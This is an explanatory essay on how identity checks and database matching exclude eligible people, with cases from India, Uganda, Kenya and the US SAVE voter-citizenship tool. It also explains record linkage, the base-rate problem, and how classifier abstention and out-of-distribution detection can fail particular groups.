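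Drèze and colleagues also questioned whether the fall in leakage during reconciliation was a real reduction in corruption. The study defined leakage as the gap between what the state sent and what households received. Suppose a dealer normally receives 100 sacks, distributes 80 and sells 20. In July he receives 69 and distributes 70, using a sack from his old stock. Measured leakage drops from 20 sacks to minus one, mainly because the state sent less. Drèze and colleagues call this a temporary recovery of past leakage. By their reading of the study's tables, leakage in the fourth month was above its earlier trend. They add that the researchers wrote their analysis plan for reconciliation only after collecting the data.

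In their reply, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have distinguished the randomised results from the others in their popular writing, but they stood by the finding. Deliveries and leakage fell abruptly in July 2017 for rice and wheat, but not for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The change was larger in areas that had used the machines for longer, as would be expected if the paper stocks had caused it. Before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas also expected the future bribe for a shop licence to be 72 per cent lower than dealers elsewhere did, which suggests they expected to steal less.

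This is strong evidence that reconciliation caused the fall in July. It does not show that a lasting policy would keep leakage down, because the state enforced the rules less and less over the four months. The share of the reduction borne by recipients also depends on the period measured. It was 34 per cent in the first month and 49 per cent over all four. The researchers prefer the first-month figure because the state followed its own rules most closely then, while their critics prefer the longer one because it covers what people actually went through.

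The two sides also disagree about a gentler version of the policy, in which each dealer would have started with a paper stock of zero. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage would still have fallen, though by less, and that recipients would not have suffered significant harm on average. They base this estimate on the differences in paper stocks created by the original lottery. Their critics consider the extrapolation very speculative. This is a reasonable use of the lottery, but Jharkhand did not try this version during the study, and an average can hide losses among households whose fingerprints always fail.

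### Andhra Pradesh and its overrides

The same economists, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, had already found much better results in another state, Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* evaluated biometric "Smartcards" used there to pay pensions and wages from a public employment scheme. The government introduced the cards in a randomised order across 158 sub-districts with 19 million people.

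Workers on the employment scheme waited 29 per cent less time for their wages, and their weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent. Leakage was 12.7 percentage points lower than in the comparison areas, where it was 30.8 per cent of spending. Government spending did not change, so money that officials had been stealing went to the workers. The researchers found no evidence that exclusion increased.

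The designs differed in ways that matter to someone like Nasra:

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Better service for recipients | Lower spending |
| Pace | Three to five years | Over 90 per cent of shops within six months |
| People without the new ID | Could still collect payments | Had to link an Aadhaar number first |
| After a failed scan | Staff could make a manual override | One-time code by phone; no effective manual override |
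| Who gained from lower leakage | Recipients | The government |

An override is a permitted way to serve someone after the automated check has failed. In Andhra Pradesh, staff could take a fingerprint on paper instead of scanning it, or a trusted local official could confirm who the person was. Muralidharan and colleagues think these overrides probably helped prevent exclusion.

The experiment did not test this directly, however, because nobody randomised the overrides, and the two states also differed in the benefit, the technology and the quality of administration. Part of the improvement in Andhra Pradesh had little to do with fingerprints. The programme also moved payment points closer to people's homes, and villagers without a card got their wages faster too. But leakage fell only for people who had enrolled, so the biometrics also helped.

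Drèze and colleagues suggest that smart cards would be simpler and more reliable than Aadhaar for rations. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that reconciliation does not need a live connection to a central database, but doubt that connectivity was the main problem. In Jharkhand, the results were no worse in places with poor data coverage, or in shops that had to work online. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference between the states mainly to political priorities.

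A later survey of 556 recipients in Krishna, the richest district of Andhra Pradesh, suggests that overrides can also work alongside Aadhaar. Village revenue officers there could confirm a person's identity when the technology failed. About 2 per cent of recipients said that a technical failure had cost them rations, and according to the survey, officials resolved these cases quickly. Five per cent of pensions also stopped temporarily during the changeover. The survey had no comparison group, and Krishna's wealth and strong complaints system made it a favourable setting.

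### India's exemption rules

Under India's Aadhaar Act of 2016, people without a number were already supposed to have another way to identify themselves. In October 2017, less than a month after Santoshi Kumari's death, the national food department told states not to remove eligible households from ration lists for lacking Aadhaar, and not to refuse food because of a missing number, a network fault or unreadable fingerprints. The authority that runs Aadhaar also issued instructions that allowed another family member to authenticate, or the shop to use an iris scan or a one-time code. If nothing worked, the dealer was to serve the person and record the exception.

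In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits, with an exception for children, and recognised that people would need fallbacks. Muralidharan and colleagues report that these fallbacks do not always exist and can be hard to use.

The best national evidence is a 2019 survey of 145,000 households, which the review discusses. It found that 2.5 per cent of respondents had lost access to a key welfare service because of Aadhaar, and that homeless and third-gender people were disproportionately affected. In the ration system, Aadhaar problems had excluded 1.5 per cent. The survey measured how many people lost benefits, but the review gives no figures for how many exemptions shops granted, so it is unclear whether the exemption rules prevented many refusals or hardly any.

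Problems unrelated to Aadhaar excluded more people: 3.2 per cent in the ration system and 5.7 per cent in pensions, where Aadhaar problems excluded only 0.5 per cent. Defenders of Aadhaar can fairly say it is one obstacle among several, and usually a smaller one. Even among people who had lost a service because of it, 67 per cent said they were satisfied with Aadhaar. The researchers attribute this to people being used to having trouble getting what the government owes them. They still consider the overall rate unacceptable, because 2 per cent of India's Aadhaar holders is more than 20 million people.

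The rest of the system also has to account for exemptions in the rules. If officials calculate a dealer's next delivery from successful scans alone, it will fall short by the amount of grain he handed out under overrides. The dealer needs credit for that grain, and each override needs a record detailed enough for someone to check later.

### Codes, faces and nominees

The usual fallback in India is a one-time code sent to a phone. It helps people who have a phone with its current number linked to their Aadhaar record, but few ration recipients in Jharkhand met both conditions. Muralidharan and colleagues also cite the case of a poor widow in Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card. Most ways of recovering her Aadhaar number required a registered phone or email address, and she had neither.

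Fallbacks are least useful when they fail for the same people as the original check. Suppose fingerprints fail for 5 per cent of recipients, and 30 per cent have no registered phone to use instead. If the two problems were unrelated, 1.5 per cent of recipients would have neither option. But if 60 per cent of those whose fingerprints fail have no registered phone, because many of them are old and poor, the figure doubles to 3 per cent.

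Field work can wear fingerprints smooth but not faces, so face recognition could help people like Nasra. In July 2025 India made face recognition mandatory for the take-home nutrition rations that village childcare centres give to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. A worker photographs the woman with a phone app, which compares the picture with the one on file. The check relies on the worker's phone and network connection. Registration also relies on Aadhaar and a code sent to a phone, so a woman may be unable to register if her husband takes the family's only phone to work.

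India still handles some fingerprint failures one group at a time. IANS's *Centre relaxes PSS procurement norms for MP farmers facing Aadhaar biometric failures* (2026), a news agency report from August, describes an exemption for farmers in Madhya Pradesh selling pulses to the government at a guaranteed price. Some could not complete a sale because the scanner repeatedly rejected their fingerprints. The government let them nominate a representative to authenticate in their place.

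The farmer still had to come to the centre in person, use up every permitted attempt and have staff verify his identity. The representative then needed a working fingerprint, a photograph and a one-time code. Payment went only to the farmer's registered bank account, a sensible safeguard because a dishonest representative could not collect the money. But once staff had confirmed the farmer's identity, the representative's fingerprint seems to have added only a successful scan for the software to record. The exemption covered two crops in one state for one season. The government also asked the state to develop face and iris checks for future cases.

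Biometric checks for cooking gas affect far more people. Since 1 October 2026, households have had to complete biometric Aadhaar authentication to keep buying refills at the subsidised price, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). In March, the petroleum ministry had said that missing authentication did not affect the supply of refills "in any case", as the public broadcaster's news service, News On AIR (2026), reported.

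The new rule spares most customers from scanning a finger for every refill, because one successful check is enough. They can authenticate at a showroom, through an app or with the person who delivers the cylinder. The home option described in NDTV's *LPG Gas Cylinder KYC* uses a smartphone, so the delivery worker's visit matters most to people without a smartphone.

By 19 September, 274 million customers had authenticated, almost 90 per cent of the total. At least 30 million had not, and the published figures do not separate people who had tried and failed from those who had refused, had not yet tried or held a duplicate connection. Customers who do not want to authenticate can still buy gas at the market price, in smaller cylinders where they are available. IANS mentions no separate arrangement for people who want to authenticate but cannot. They would apparently also pay the market price,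 losing a subsidy worth about 210 rupees on a standard cylinder.

The government's case for the rule is that subsidised cylinders end up in restaurants and factories. There is decent evidence that Aadhaar can reduce this. In a study reviewed by Muralidharan and colleagues, Barnwal examined what happened when an earlier scheme that paid the gas subsidy through Aadhaar was introduced and then suddenly cancelled. Household purchases fell by 11 to 14 per cent under the scheme and recovered when it ended, while black-market prices fell by 13 to 19 per cent after the cancellation, as illegal gas became easier to find again. Purchases fell most among the heaviest buyers, which suggests that the scheme reduced fraud more than it deprived genuine households. But Barnwal had no matched data on what households received, so some of them may have lost gas they were entitled to.

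Before the October rule, Moneylife's *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG* argued that the state may demand Aadhaar for a subsidy but has no legal basis to demand it from customers who pay full price. The market-price option largely meets this objection, but it does not help a poor household that needs the subsidy and has nobody whose fingerprint or face the software will accept.

### Uganda's national ID requirement

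In Uganda, many people were excluded before any scan could fail, because they could not get the national ID card. The government required the card for the Senior Citizens Grant, a small monthly payment to people aged 80 and over, and many public health centres asked patients for it. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), a report by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan organisations, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights and Unwanted Witness, estimates that up to a third of adults still had no card. It describes health workers turning away pregnant women, and old people losing the grant because the register had their date of birth wrong.

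The report relies heavily on interviews, so its evidence on how people were refused is stronger than its evidence on how often. The error in the date of birth shows particularly clearly how a record can exclude someone. If a clerk had registered an 82-year-old woman as 72, she could have a valid card and perfect fingerprints and still be refused, because a successful scan would only confirm that she was the person listed as too young.

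The two Ugandan organisations went to court in 2021 over a plan to require the national ID for Covid-19 vaccination, and the government soon agreed to accept other documents. In 2022, they and a third group, the Health Equity and Policy Initiative, brought a wider case in the High Court over the grant and health care. They asked the court to make the government accept other proof of identity from people who had no national ID, but did not ask it to abolish the ID.

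## Matching people against government databases that are incomplete or out of date

In Uganda, an old woman could miss out on a grant even when a scanner identified her correctly, because the register had her birth date wrong. The same problem can arise whenever a system relies on databases that other offices keep for other purposes. One of the best-documented recent cases is an American tool that compares voters with federal records to look for non-citizens. It has wrongly flagged many immigrants who had become citizens, often because the records it searched dated from before their naturalisation.

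### How software links two records

Record linkage means deciding whether entries in two databases describe the same person. The simplest method is exact matching on a shared ID number, but it fails if a single digit is mistyped.

Approximate matching on names, birth dates and addresses tolerates small differences, such as "Nasira" for "Nasra". Comparing every record in a database of a million people with every record in another of the same size would take a trillion comparisons, so programs usually compare only records that agree on something, such as the year of birth. Nasra's clinic file and ration record give different birth years, so a program that required the years to match would never compare the two.

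If the program compares two records, it has to weigh the evidence that they belong to the same person. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. For each field, let *m* be the chance that two records of the same person agree, and *u* the chance that records of two different people agree. Agreement multiplies the odds that the records belong together by *m*/*u*, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). The program links the records if the final odds are above an upper threshold, keeps them apart if the odds are below a lower one, and leaves the cases in between for a clerk.

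Suppose the year of birth agrees in 95 per cent of same-person pairs and in 2 per cent of others. A disagreement then multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by 0.05/0.98, or about one-twentieth. But among people whose birth years clerks have guessed, same-person pairs might agree only 40 per cent of the time, so the correct factor would be 0.60/0.98, or about three-fifths. A programmer who estimates *m*, the agreement rate for same-person pairs, from people with birth certificates will count the discrepancy about 12 times too heavily against Nasra. The method also usually treats errors in different fields as unrelated, although a clerk who doesn't speak her language may well get both the name and the year wrong.

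The opposite mistake is to link her to a stranger. If the stranger is in the register of deaths, Nasra's rations may stop.

Even when a system matches a person to the right record, it can give a wrong answer if a field in that record is out of date. The office that receives the value may not see how old it is. A missing value can do the same harm if the software treats whatever it cannot find as false.

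### How SAVE came to check voters

The American tool is SAVE, short for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. SAVE grew out of a 1986 law that required the federal government to give states a way to check immigration status, and benefit offices used it to find out whether immigrants qualified. Some states also used it to check voters, but they had to pay, search for one person at a time and supply a DHS number. Election offices often lack that number, and most people born in the United States never receive one.

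In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to help states check the citizenship of voters. By late May, DHS had linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans. States could then search SAVE for free with a full Social Security number or its last four digits, and could upload whole lists of voters. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that a USCIS official said his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks. DHS later connected more sources, including passport records.

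Solicitor General D. John Sauer (2026) described how a search works in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, the government's request that the Supreme Court let the searches continue. He wrote that the state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and Social Security number. The Social Security Administration then reports whether these match its file and returns a citizenship code. "A" means a US citizen, other letters cover kinds of foreign resident, and some records have no code. If the record confirms that the voter is a citizen, the search ends.

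Otherwise, if the state or the Social Security file can supply a DHS number, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems, and an analyst reviews the case if those systems do not confirm citizenship. Voters whose DHS number cannot be found have the least protection, because the automated search stops and the state has to find more information or ask them for proof.

Governments use the tool for more than checking voters. By Sauer's count, federal agencies have submitted more than 298 million requests, mostly through the new functions. States must use the updated tool to check applicants for commercial driving licences, and many also use it to check benefit claims, so the same stale records could cause someone to lose money or a job.

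### Why naturalised citizens look like foreigners

Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. They don't have to tell the Social Security Administration about their new status until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit, so someone who naturalises at 30 could remain listed as a foreigner until retirement. The agency also began recording citizenship only about 40 years ago (Putterman, 2026, *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?*), so older entries may lack this information.

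In internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025, DHS warned that inaccurate Social Security data could produce incomplete or false results. DHS's own records hold some of the most accurate information on who has naturalised, and they had the correct status for many of these voters. But a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could not search those records without the voter's DHS number.

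People who acquired citizenship through their parents are especially hard to confirm as citizens. Anthony Nel came to Texas from South Africa at age eight and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. USCIS warns in a fact sheet that SAVE may be unable to confirm the citizenship of people like him, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*. Nel had a US passport and had voted for almost ten years. His county sent him one letter asking for proof, and he did not want to send a copy of his passport by email or post. The county cancelled his voter registration before he could show the passport in person.

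### Two sets of instructions: Texas and Missouri

In October 2025 Texas announced that it had run its whole voter roll through SAVE. The tool flagged 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among more than 18 million voters, or about 0.015 per cent. Texas sent the names to 177 counties to investigate. Missouri, which had searched a much smaller group, told clerks to suspend flagged voters before investigating them.

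| | Texas | Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| Voters searched | The whole roll | About 6,000 whom officials had reason to doubt |
| Instruction to clerks | Investigate, and ask for proof if citizenship remains unclear | Suspend flagged voters while the state checks them |
| Voting during the check | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Time to reply to a letter | 30 days, then cancellation | 90 days, under the state's plan |

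Texas officials considered the SAVE results a "strong match" but told counties to treat them as weak matches, so that each county would do its own research. They gave little guidance on how to do it. Some clerks looked for other records, while many just sent voters a notice. The state had not compared the list with the files of its Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences and requires proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote there. Votebeat found that at least 193 of the 565 flagged voters in seven counties had registered through that department.

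The investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 Texas counties. In the 97 counties that supplied data, more than 5 per cent of the people on the list proved to be citizens. This is a minimum, because it includes only people whose citizenship someone confirmed. Counts for a single county can also differ widely. In Travis County, the investigation found that 11 of the 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state, but The Washington Times (2026) later reported the county's own figure as 65.

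Denton County had 84 flagged voters when NPR reported on the county in December 2025. Fourteen had proved that they were citizens, and another 14 had stated on their forms that they were not, but staff had registered them anyway. The county cancelled the other 56 registrations because those voters had not replied to the letter. One of them was Nel, a citizen, so failing to reply did not prove that a voter was a foreigner.

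SAVE did find some people who should not have been on the rolls. Across at least seven Texas counties, clerks had mistakenly registered 94 people who had declared on their forms that they were not citizens. None of them had voted. Clerks could have found these errors by rereading the forms alone, but running the whole roll through SAVE showed them which ones to check.

Missouri's errors were proportionally worse. Clerks recognised neighbours on their lists, and people they had helped to register at naturalisation ceremonies. About 70 clerks, from both parties, complained in writing. After DHS added passport data, the state issued revised lists in January 2026. St. Louis County's fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. The state had chosen to search people it already suspected. If it suspected them because of an old record of foreign status, it had selected the group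 whose Social Security records were also likely to be out of date.

Missouri told clerks to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error, but by then the suspensions had lasted for weeks. When reporters asked the secretary of state whether it was a problem to bar voters before checking the results, he called it a "good point".

Utah consulted other records before it contacted anyone. According to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, officials checked 2 million voters against driving licence data, which left 71,314 unclear cases. SAVE reduced these to 8,836, and staff cut that to 486 by reviewing files by hand. The state wrote to those 486 people, received 52 replies and confirmed one non-citizen, who had never voted. The true number could be higher, since most people did not reply. But using SAVE spared about 62,000 people a letter, which suggests that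 it is more useful for confirming citizens than for identifying non-citizens.

### The government's accuracy figures and its defence

By September 2026 the updated SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential non-citizens. The government has not published how many of the flags were wrong, and some counties could not provide that number either. Polk County in Florida told Putterman that it had removed 69 confirmed non-citizens but could not report how many people the tool had flagged.

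USCIS told Congress that its accuracy rate was 98 per cent in 2025, down from 99 per cent in 2024, and the agency lowered its target from 99 to 97 per cent. The Washington Times explains that these figures cover only manual reviews by staff. They do not measure the automated search or what the states do with its results, so they do not show that 98 per cent of flagged voters are foreigners.

The government's main defence is that SAVE does not disqualify anyone. Sauer argues that a result only shows whether federal records confirm citizenship, and that states must seek further verification and notify voters before removing them. He adds that the 2025 changes let SAVE confirm many more citizens, and that the lower courts never found it had become less accurate.

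Sauer's argument has considerable merit. The old version could not confirm most people born in the United States, and the suspensions in Missouri were the state's own decision. But the results are not always as neutral as he suggests. According to the district court's opinion, one possible response is "Lawful Permanent Resident", which any clerk will read as "not a citizen". DHS also referred more than 20,000 flagged names to its own investigators, so a voter whom the government merely cannot confirm as a citizen may face a criminal investigation.

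The old version was also so awkward that few states could use it on a whole roll. An easier tool can produce more wrong flags in total, even if it makes fewer errors per search, because states run more searches with it.

### Why most flags can be wrong even when errors are rare

The base-rate problem is that the share of flags that are wrong depends on how rare the thing being sought is, as well as on how accurate the check is.

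If a roll of a million voters included 100 non-citizens, a check that caught 95 per cent of the non-citizens and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the citizens would flag 95 non-citizens and about 1,000 citizens.

| | On the roll | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens | 100 | 95 |
| Citizens | 999,900 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,095 |

The check is right for about 99.9 per cent of voters, but only 95 of the 1,095 flags, or 9 per cent, are correct. If 10,000 people on the roll were non-citizens, the same check would flag 9,500 of them and 990 citizens, so 91 per cent of its flags would be correct.

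Suppose the county writes to all 1,095 people. Half of the citizens send proof and none of the non-citizens do. The county then cancels the registrations of everyone who did not reply, 500 citizens and 95 non-citizens. The people who did not reply are more likely to be non-citizens than the flagged group as a whole, but 84 per cent of them are still citizens.

A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If a check of passport records clears 90 per cent of the wrongly flagged citizens and mistakenly clears 5 per cent of the non-citizens, about 100 citizens and 90 non-citizens remain flagged. Checking the same Social Security file again would clear nobody, because the outdated entries would still be there.

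The real SAVE makes fewer mistakes per voter than the check in this example. It flagged only 0.015 per cent of Texas's roll, so its rate of wrong flags there cannot have been higher than that. The example shows why officials cannot judge a flag from a low overall error rate and needed to follow up each case before drawing conclusions. Because SAVE's error rate is lower, the example does not show that most of Texas's flags were wrong.

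As in Jharkhand, the average also doesn't show who bears the errors. If all 1,000 wrong flags in the example fall on 50,000 naturalised citizens, each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, which is 20 times the average for citizens, while citizens by birth have no chance of it.

### The 2026 court rulings on SAVE

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the new SAVE in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused an emergency order that November because the groups had not yet shown irreparable harm. By the time she ruled on the whole case, they could cite naturalised citizens whose voter registrations Texas counties had cancelled.

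On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan struck down the 2025 changes. She found that the agencies had violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act by sharing Social Security records, and had failed to consult the public properly. Within three days the government had disabled bulk uploads and searches by Social Security number, according to the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026).

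A federal court in Florida then ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, because DHS had promised them these functions when it settled their lawsuit. For a time, only states that had joined that lawsuit could search their whole rolls. Other states could still pursue names they already had. Texas continued its investigations, even though its secretary of state had written to USCIS in April with doubts about the data, as Votebeat reported.

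An appeals court refused in September to suspend Sooknanan's order. The Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). Federal law bars states from removing voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election but allows decisions about individuals. The majority reasoned that the order was preventing the government from helping with those individual inquiries, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens who might lose their registration.

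*Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (News From The States, 2026) reported three days later that election experts expected little immediate effect on the November midterms. The Supreme Court's order allows states to use the expanded tool while the appeal continues but does not decide whether the tool is lawful. The final decision may not resolve much about accuracy either, because Sooknanan ruled on other grounds and did not decide the plaintiffs' separate claims that the records were too inaccurate under the Privacy Act.

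### Kenyans in the refugee database

Correct fingerprint matches have kept Kenyan citizens from getting national ID cards. During droughts from the 1990s onwards, some Kenyan families in the north-east registered as refugees in the camps around Dadaab, where they could get food and medical care. Many were children, and when they turned 18 and applied for an ID card, officials found their fingerprints in the refugee database and refused them as foreigners.

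The fingerprints did belong to the applicants, but it was a mistake to infer that they were foreign nationals from a record kept mainly to distribute aid. Haki na Sheria, a rights group based in Garissa, estimates that this double registration affects at least 40,000 people. Without an ID card, an adult in Kenya cannot vote and will struggle to get a formal job or open a bank account.

The main remedy has been vetting, in which officials and local elders examine a person's family history. If they accept that she is Kenyan, the authorities can remove her from the refugee database and issue her ID card. Vetting has cleared thousands of people, but some have waited for years. In February 2025 President William Ruto ended the additional vetting that ID applicants in border counties had long faced. The change makes applications easier for most people there but does not by itself delete anyone's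 refugee record.

### India's "logical discrepancies"

India's Election Commission began an intensive revision of its voter rolls in 2025, starting with the state of Bihar. The draft roll there left out about 6.5 million of nearly 79 million names, mostly because officials believed the voters had died, moved away or registered twice. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the missing names and the reasons, so people could find out and object.

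In West Bengal, the commission also used software to compare voters with the roll from 2002. Voters had to show a link to an entry on that roll, either their own or a relative's. The software then flagged about 12.5 million people for what the commission called "logical discrepancies", such as a father's name that did not match, a parent less than 15 years older than the voter, or six or more people who claimed the same parent.

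Some of these rules flag correct records as errors because the person's life is unusual. A Supreme Court judge pointed out that child marriage happens in India, so a mother may well be only 14 years older than her son. The rule on names has a similar weakness, because Bengali names, like Arabic ones, can have several Latin spellings. When a rule flags about one voter in six, the flagged records can't all be rare mistakes.

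In January 2026 the Court told the commission to display the flagged names in local offices, to let people send a representative to their hearing, and to give receipts for the documents they handed in. When the commission published the roll at the end of February, about 6 million cases were still undecided, and the Court had assigned judicial officers to settle them. By the commission's figures, the officers restored more than half of these voters and removed about 2.7 million. Those removed could appeal to special tribunals, but the state voted in April, and an appeal that succeeded after polling day came too late for that election.

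## Recognising a case the system cannot classify

The West Bengal software flagged about one voter in six. Many systems have the opposite fault and rarely flag anyone, because they sort people with a classifier, a model trained on past cases to put each new case in a category.

### Why a classifier always has an answer

Suppose the food aid programme trains a classifier on old files to predict whether an applicant is a national, a foreign national with a residence permit, or a foreign national without one. The model computes a score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

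probability of a category = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all categories

The model's probabilities for the three categories always add up to 1, even if the applicant is stateless and belongs to none of them. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the first category a probability of 97.6 per cent. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 give it the same probability, because only the differences between scores matter. So a high probability means that one category fits much better than the others, but that category may still fit badly.

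More training on the same categories does not teach a system to recognise cases outside them. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a model trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because nothing in its training rewarded it for learning what sets aeroplanes apart. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf had already shown in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a common type of neural network is almost always highly confident about inputs very unlike its training data.

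### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

A classifier can be designed to abstain from classifying a case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such designs, distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. The case may be ambiguous, falling between known categories, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data.

A man with a birth certificate from one country and a voter card from its neighbour is an ambiguous case, which an official can resolve by finding out more about him. A stateless woman is a novel case for a model whose categories all assume a nationality. More documents will not make her fit, so someone has to add a category or decide her case without one.

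More training data may not help with ambiguity either. The survey notes that the files may lack the one fact that would separate two categories, or the model may be too simple to capture the real pattern.

### The reject option and selective classification

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention *c*. If the most likely category has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. The classifier should therefore abstain when

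*p* ≤ 1 − *c*

If *c* is 0.2, the system answers only when *p* is above 80 per cent. This rule gives the lowest possible average loss only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The estimates are likely to be worst for groups with few past cases. The simple version of the rule also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although refusing food to someone who is entitled to it may do far more harm than feeding someone who is not. Nor does the rule stop the system from answering when the model classifies a stateless applicant as a national with 97.6 per cent confidence.

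Selective classification leaves out the costs and lets the designer choose a confidence threshold directly. Two numbers then describe the result:

- coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases
- selective error rate = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate. With enough checked cases from the same population, a designer can pick a threshold that very probably keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. But the limit applies to the average over everyone the model answers for, and a small group hardly affects that average.

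### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) shows that letting a model abstain on doubtful cases often helps the people it classifies least accurately less than it helps others, and sometimes makes their results worse. The researchers trained standard classifiers on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, each containing a clue that usually, but not always, points to the right answer. In a dataset of celebrity photos, for example, most blond people are women, so a model trained to recognise blond hair learns to treat a male face as evidence against it. The researchers grouped the cases by the clue and the true answer, then raised the confidence threshold for answering and measured accuracy in each group.

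As the model abstained more, average accuracy rose in all five collections, but the results varied for the group that started with the lowest accuracy. In the celebrity photos, where this group tends to be blond men, its accuracy fell. In three collections it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth, MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When it went from answering every case to answering half, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

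The explanation is that the worst groups contain many confident mistakes, which a threshold does not remove. Suppose a model is right about 40 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, and that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both, counting wrong answers as negative. A threshold set one standard deviation from zero has these effects:

| | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with the threshold | Cases answered |
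|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Second group | 90% | 98% | 62% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric curves of this kind, abstaining raises accuracy in a group if the model was right more than half the time before it could abstain, and lowers it if the model was wrong more than half the time.

The food aid classifier may learn to label applicants as foreign if they have no birth certificate and an accent from across the border. If Nasra's mother was a national, the model could misclassify her with high confidence, and a confidence threshold would not send her file to a human reviewer.

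Jones and colleagues tested a fix called group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to reduce the average loss of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average loss over everyone. This made accuracy much more equal across groups when the model never abstained, and accuracy in the worst groups rose as the model abstained more. But the training data must include each person's group, and many registers do not record who is stateless.

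The experiments measured accuracy among the cases a model answered. A group can also lose out because the model answers few of its cases and leaves the rest to wait for an official. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can amplify disparities because uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict pupils' answers and set them to abstain on 20 per cent of cases. Abstention rates differed little by gender (19 to 22 per cent) but more by age (15 to 18 per cent for younger pupils and 22 to 29 per cent for older ones).

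More recent work tries to measure or limit the problem. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports the worst group's error rate together with a coverage gap, which is the share of all cases the model answered minus the share it answered in the least-answered group. The gap can help show when a group's error rate is low because the model abstained on most of its cases. The paper also leaves out a group's error rate if the model answered fewer than 25 of its cases.

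*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. When a small subgroup has little data, the method relies on the larger groups that contain it. This spares small groups needless delay, but it is risky for misfit cases. Nasra, for example, may on paper most resemble the larger group of foreigners without permits.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses a model's uncertainty as an excuse to put off people it would rather not serve.

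### Detecting cases outside every category

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify novel cases directly. The related task of open-set classification is to sort cases into known categories while recognising those that belong to none. A detector gives each case a strangeness score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. One common score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the centre of the nearest category, allowing for how widely the category spreads in each direction:

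distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's numerical summary of the case, μ is the centre of the category and Σ describes its spread.

Neither score is generally guaranteed to catch novel cases. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of cases from known categories. Scores based on confidence also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of cases from outside those categories. If those rates applied to 10,000 food aid applicants, of whom 200 were stateless, the detector would flag 490 ordinary applicants and fewer than 80 stateless ones. Detection improved with model size, but slowly.

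An "anything else" category works only if its training examples resemble the outsiders who turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble recognising hamsters and mice. Similarly, a model that learned "other" from refugees' files may not recognise a stateless person who has never crossed a border.

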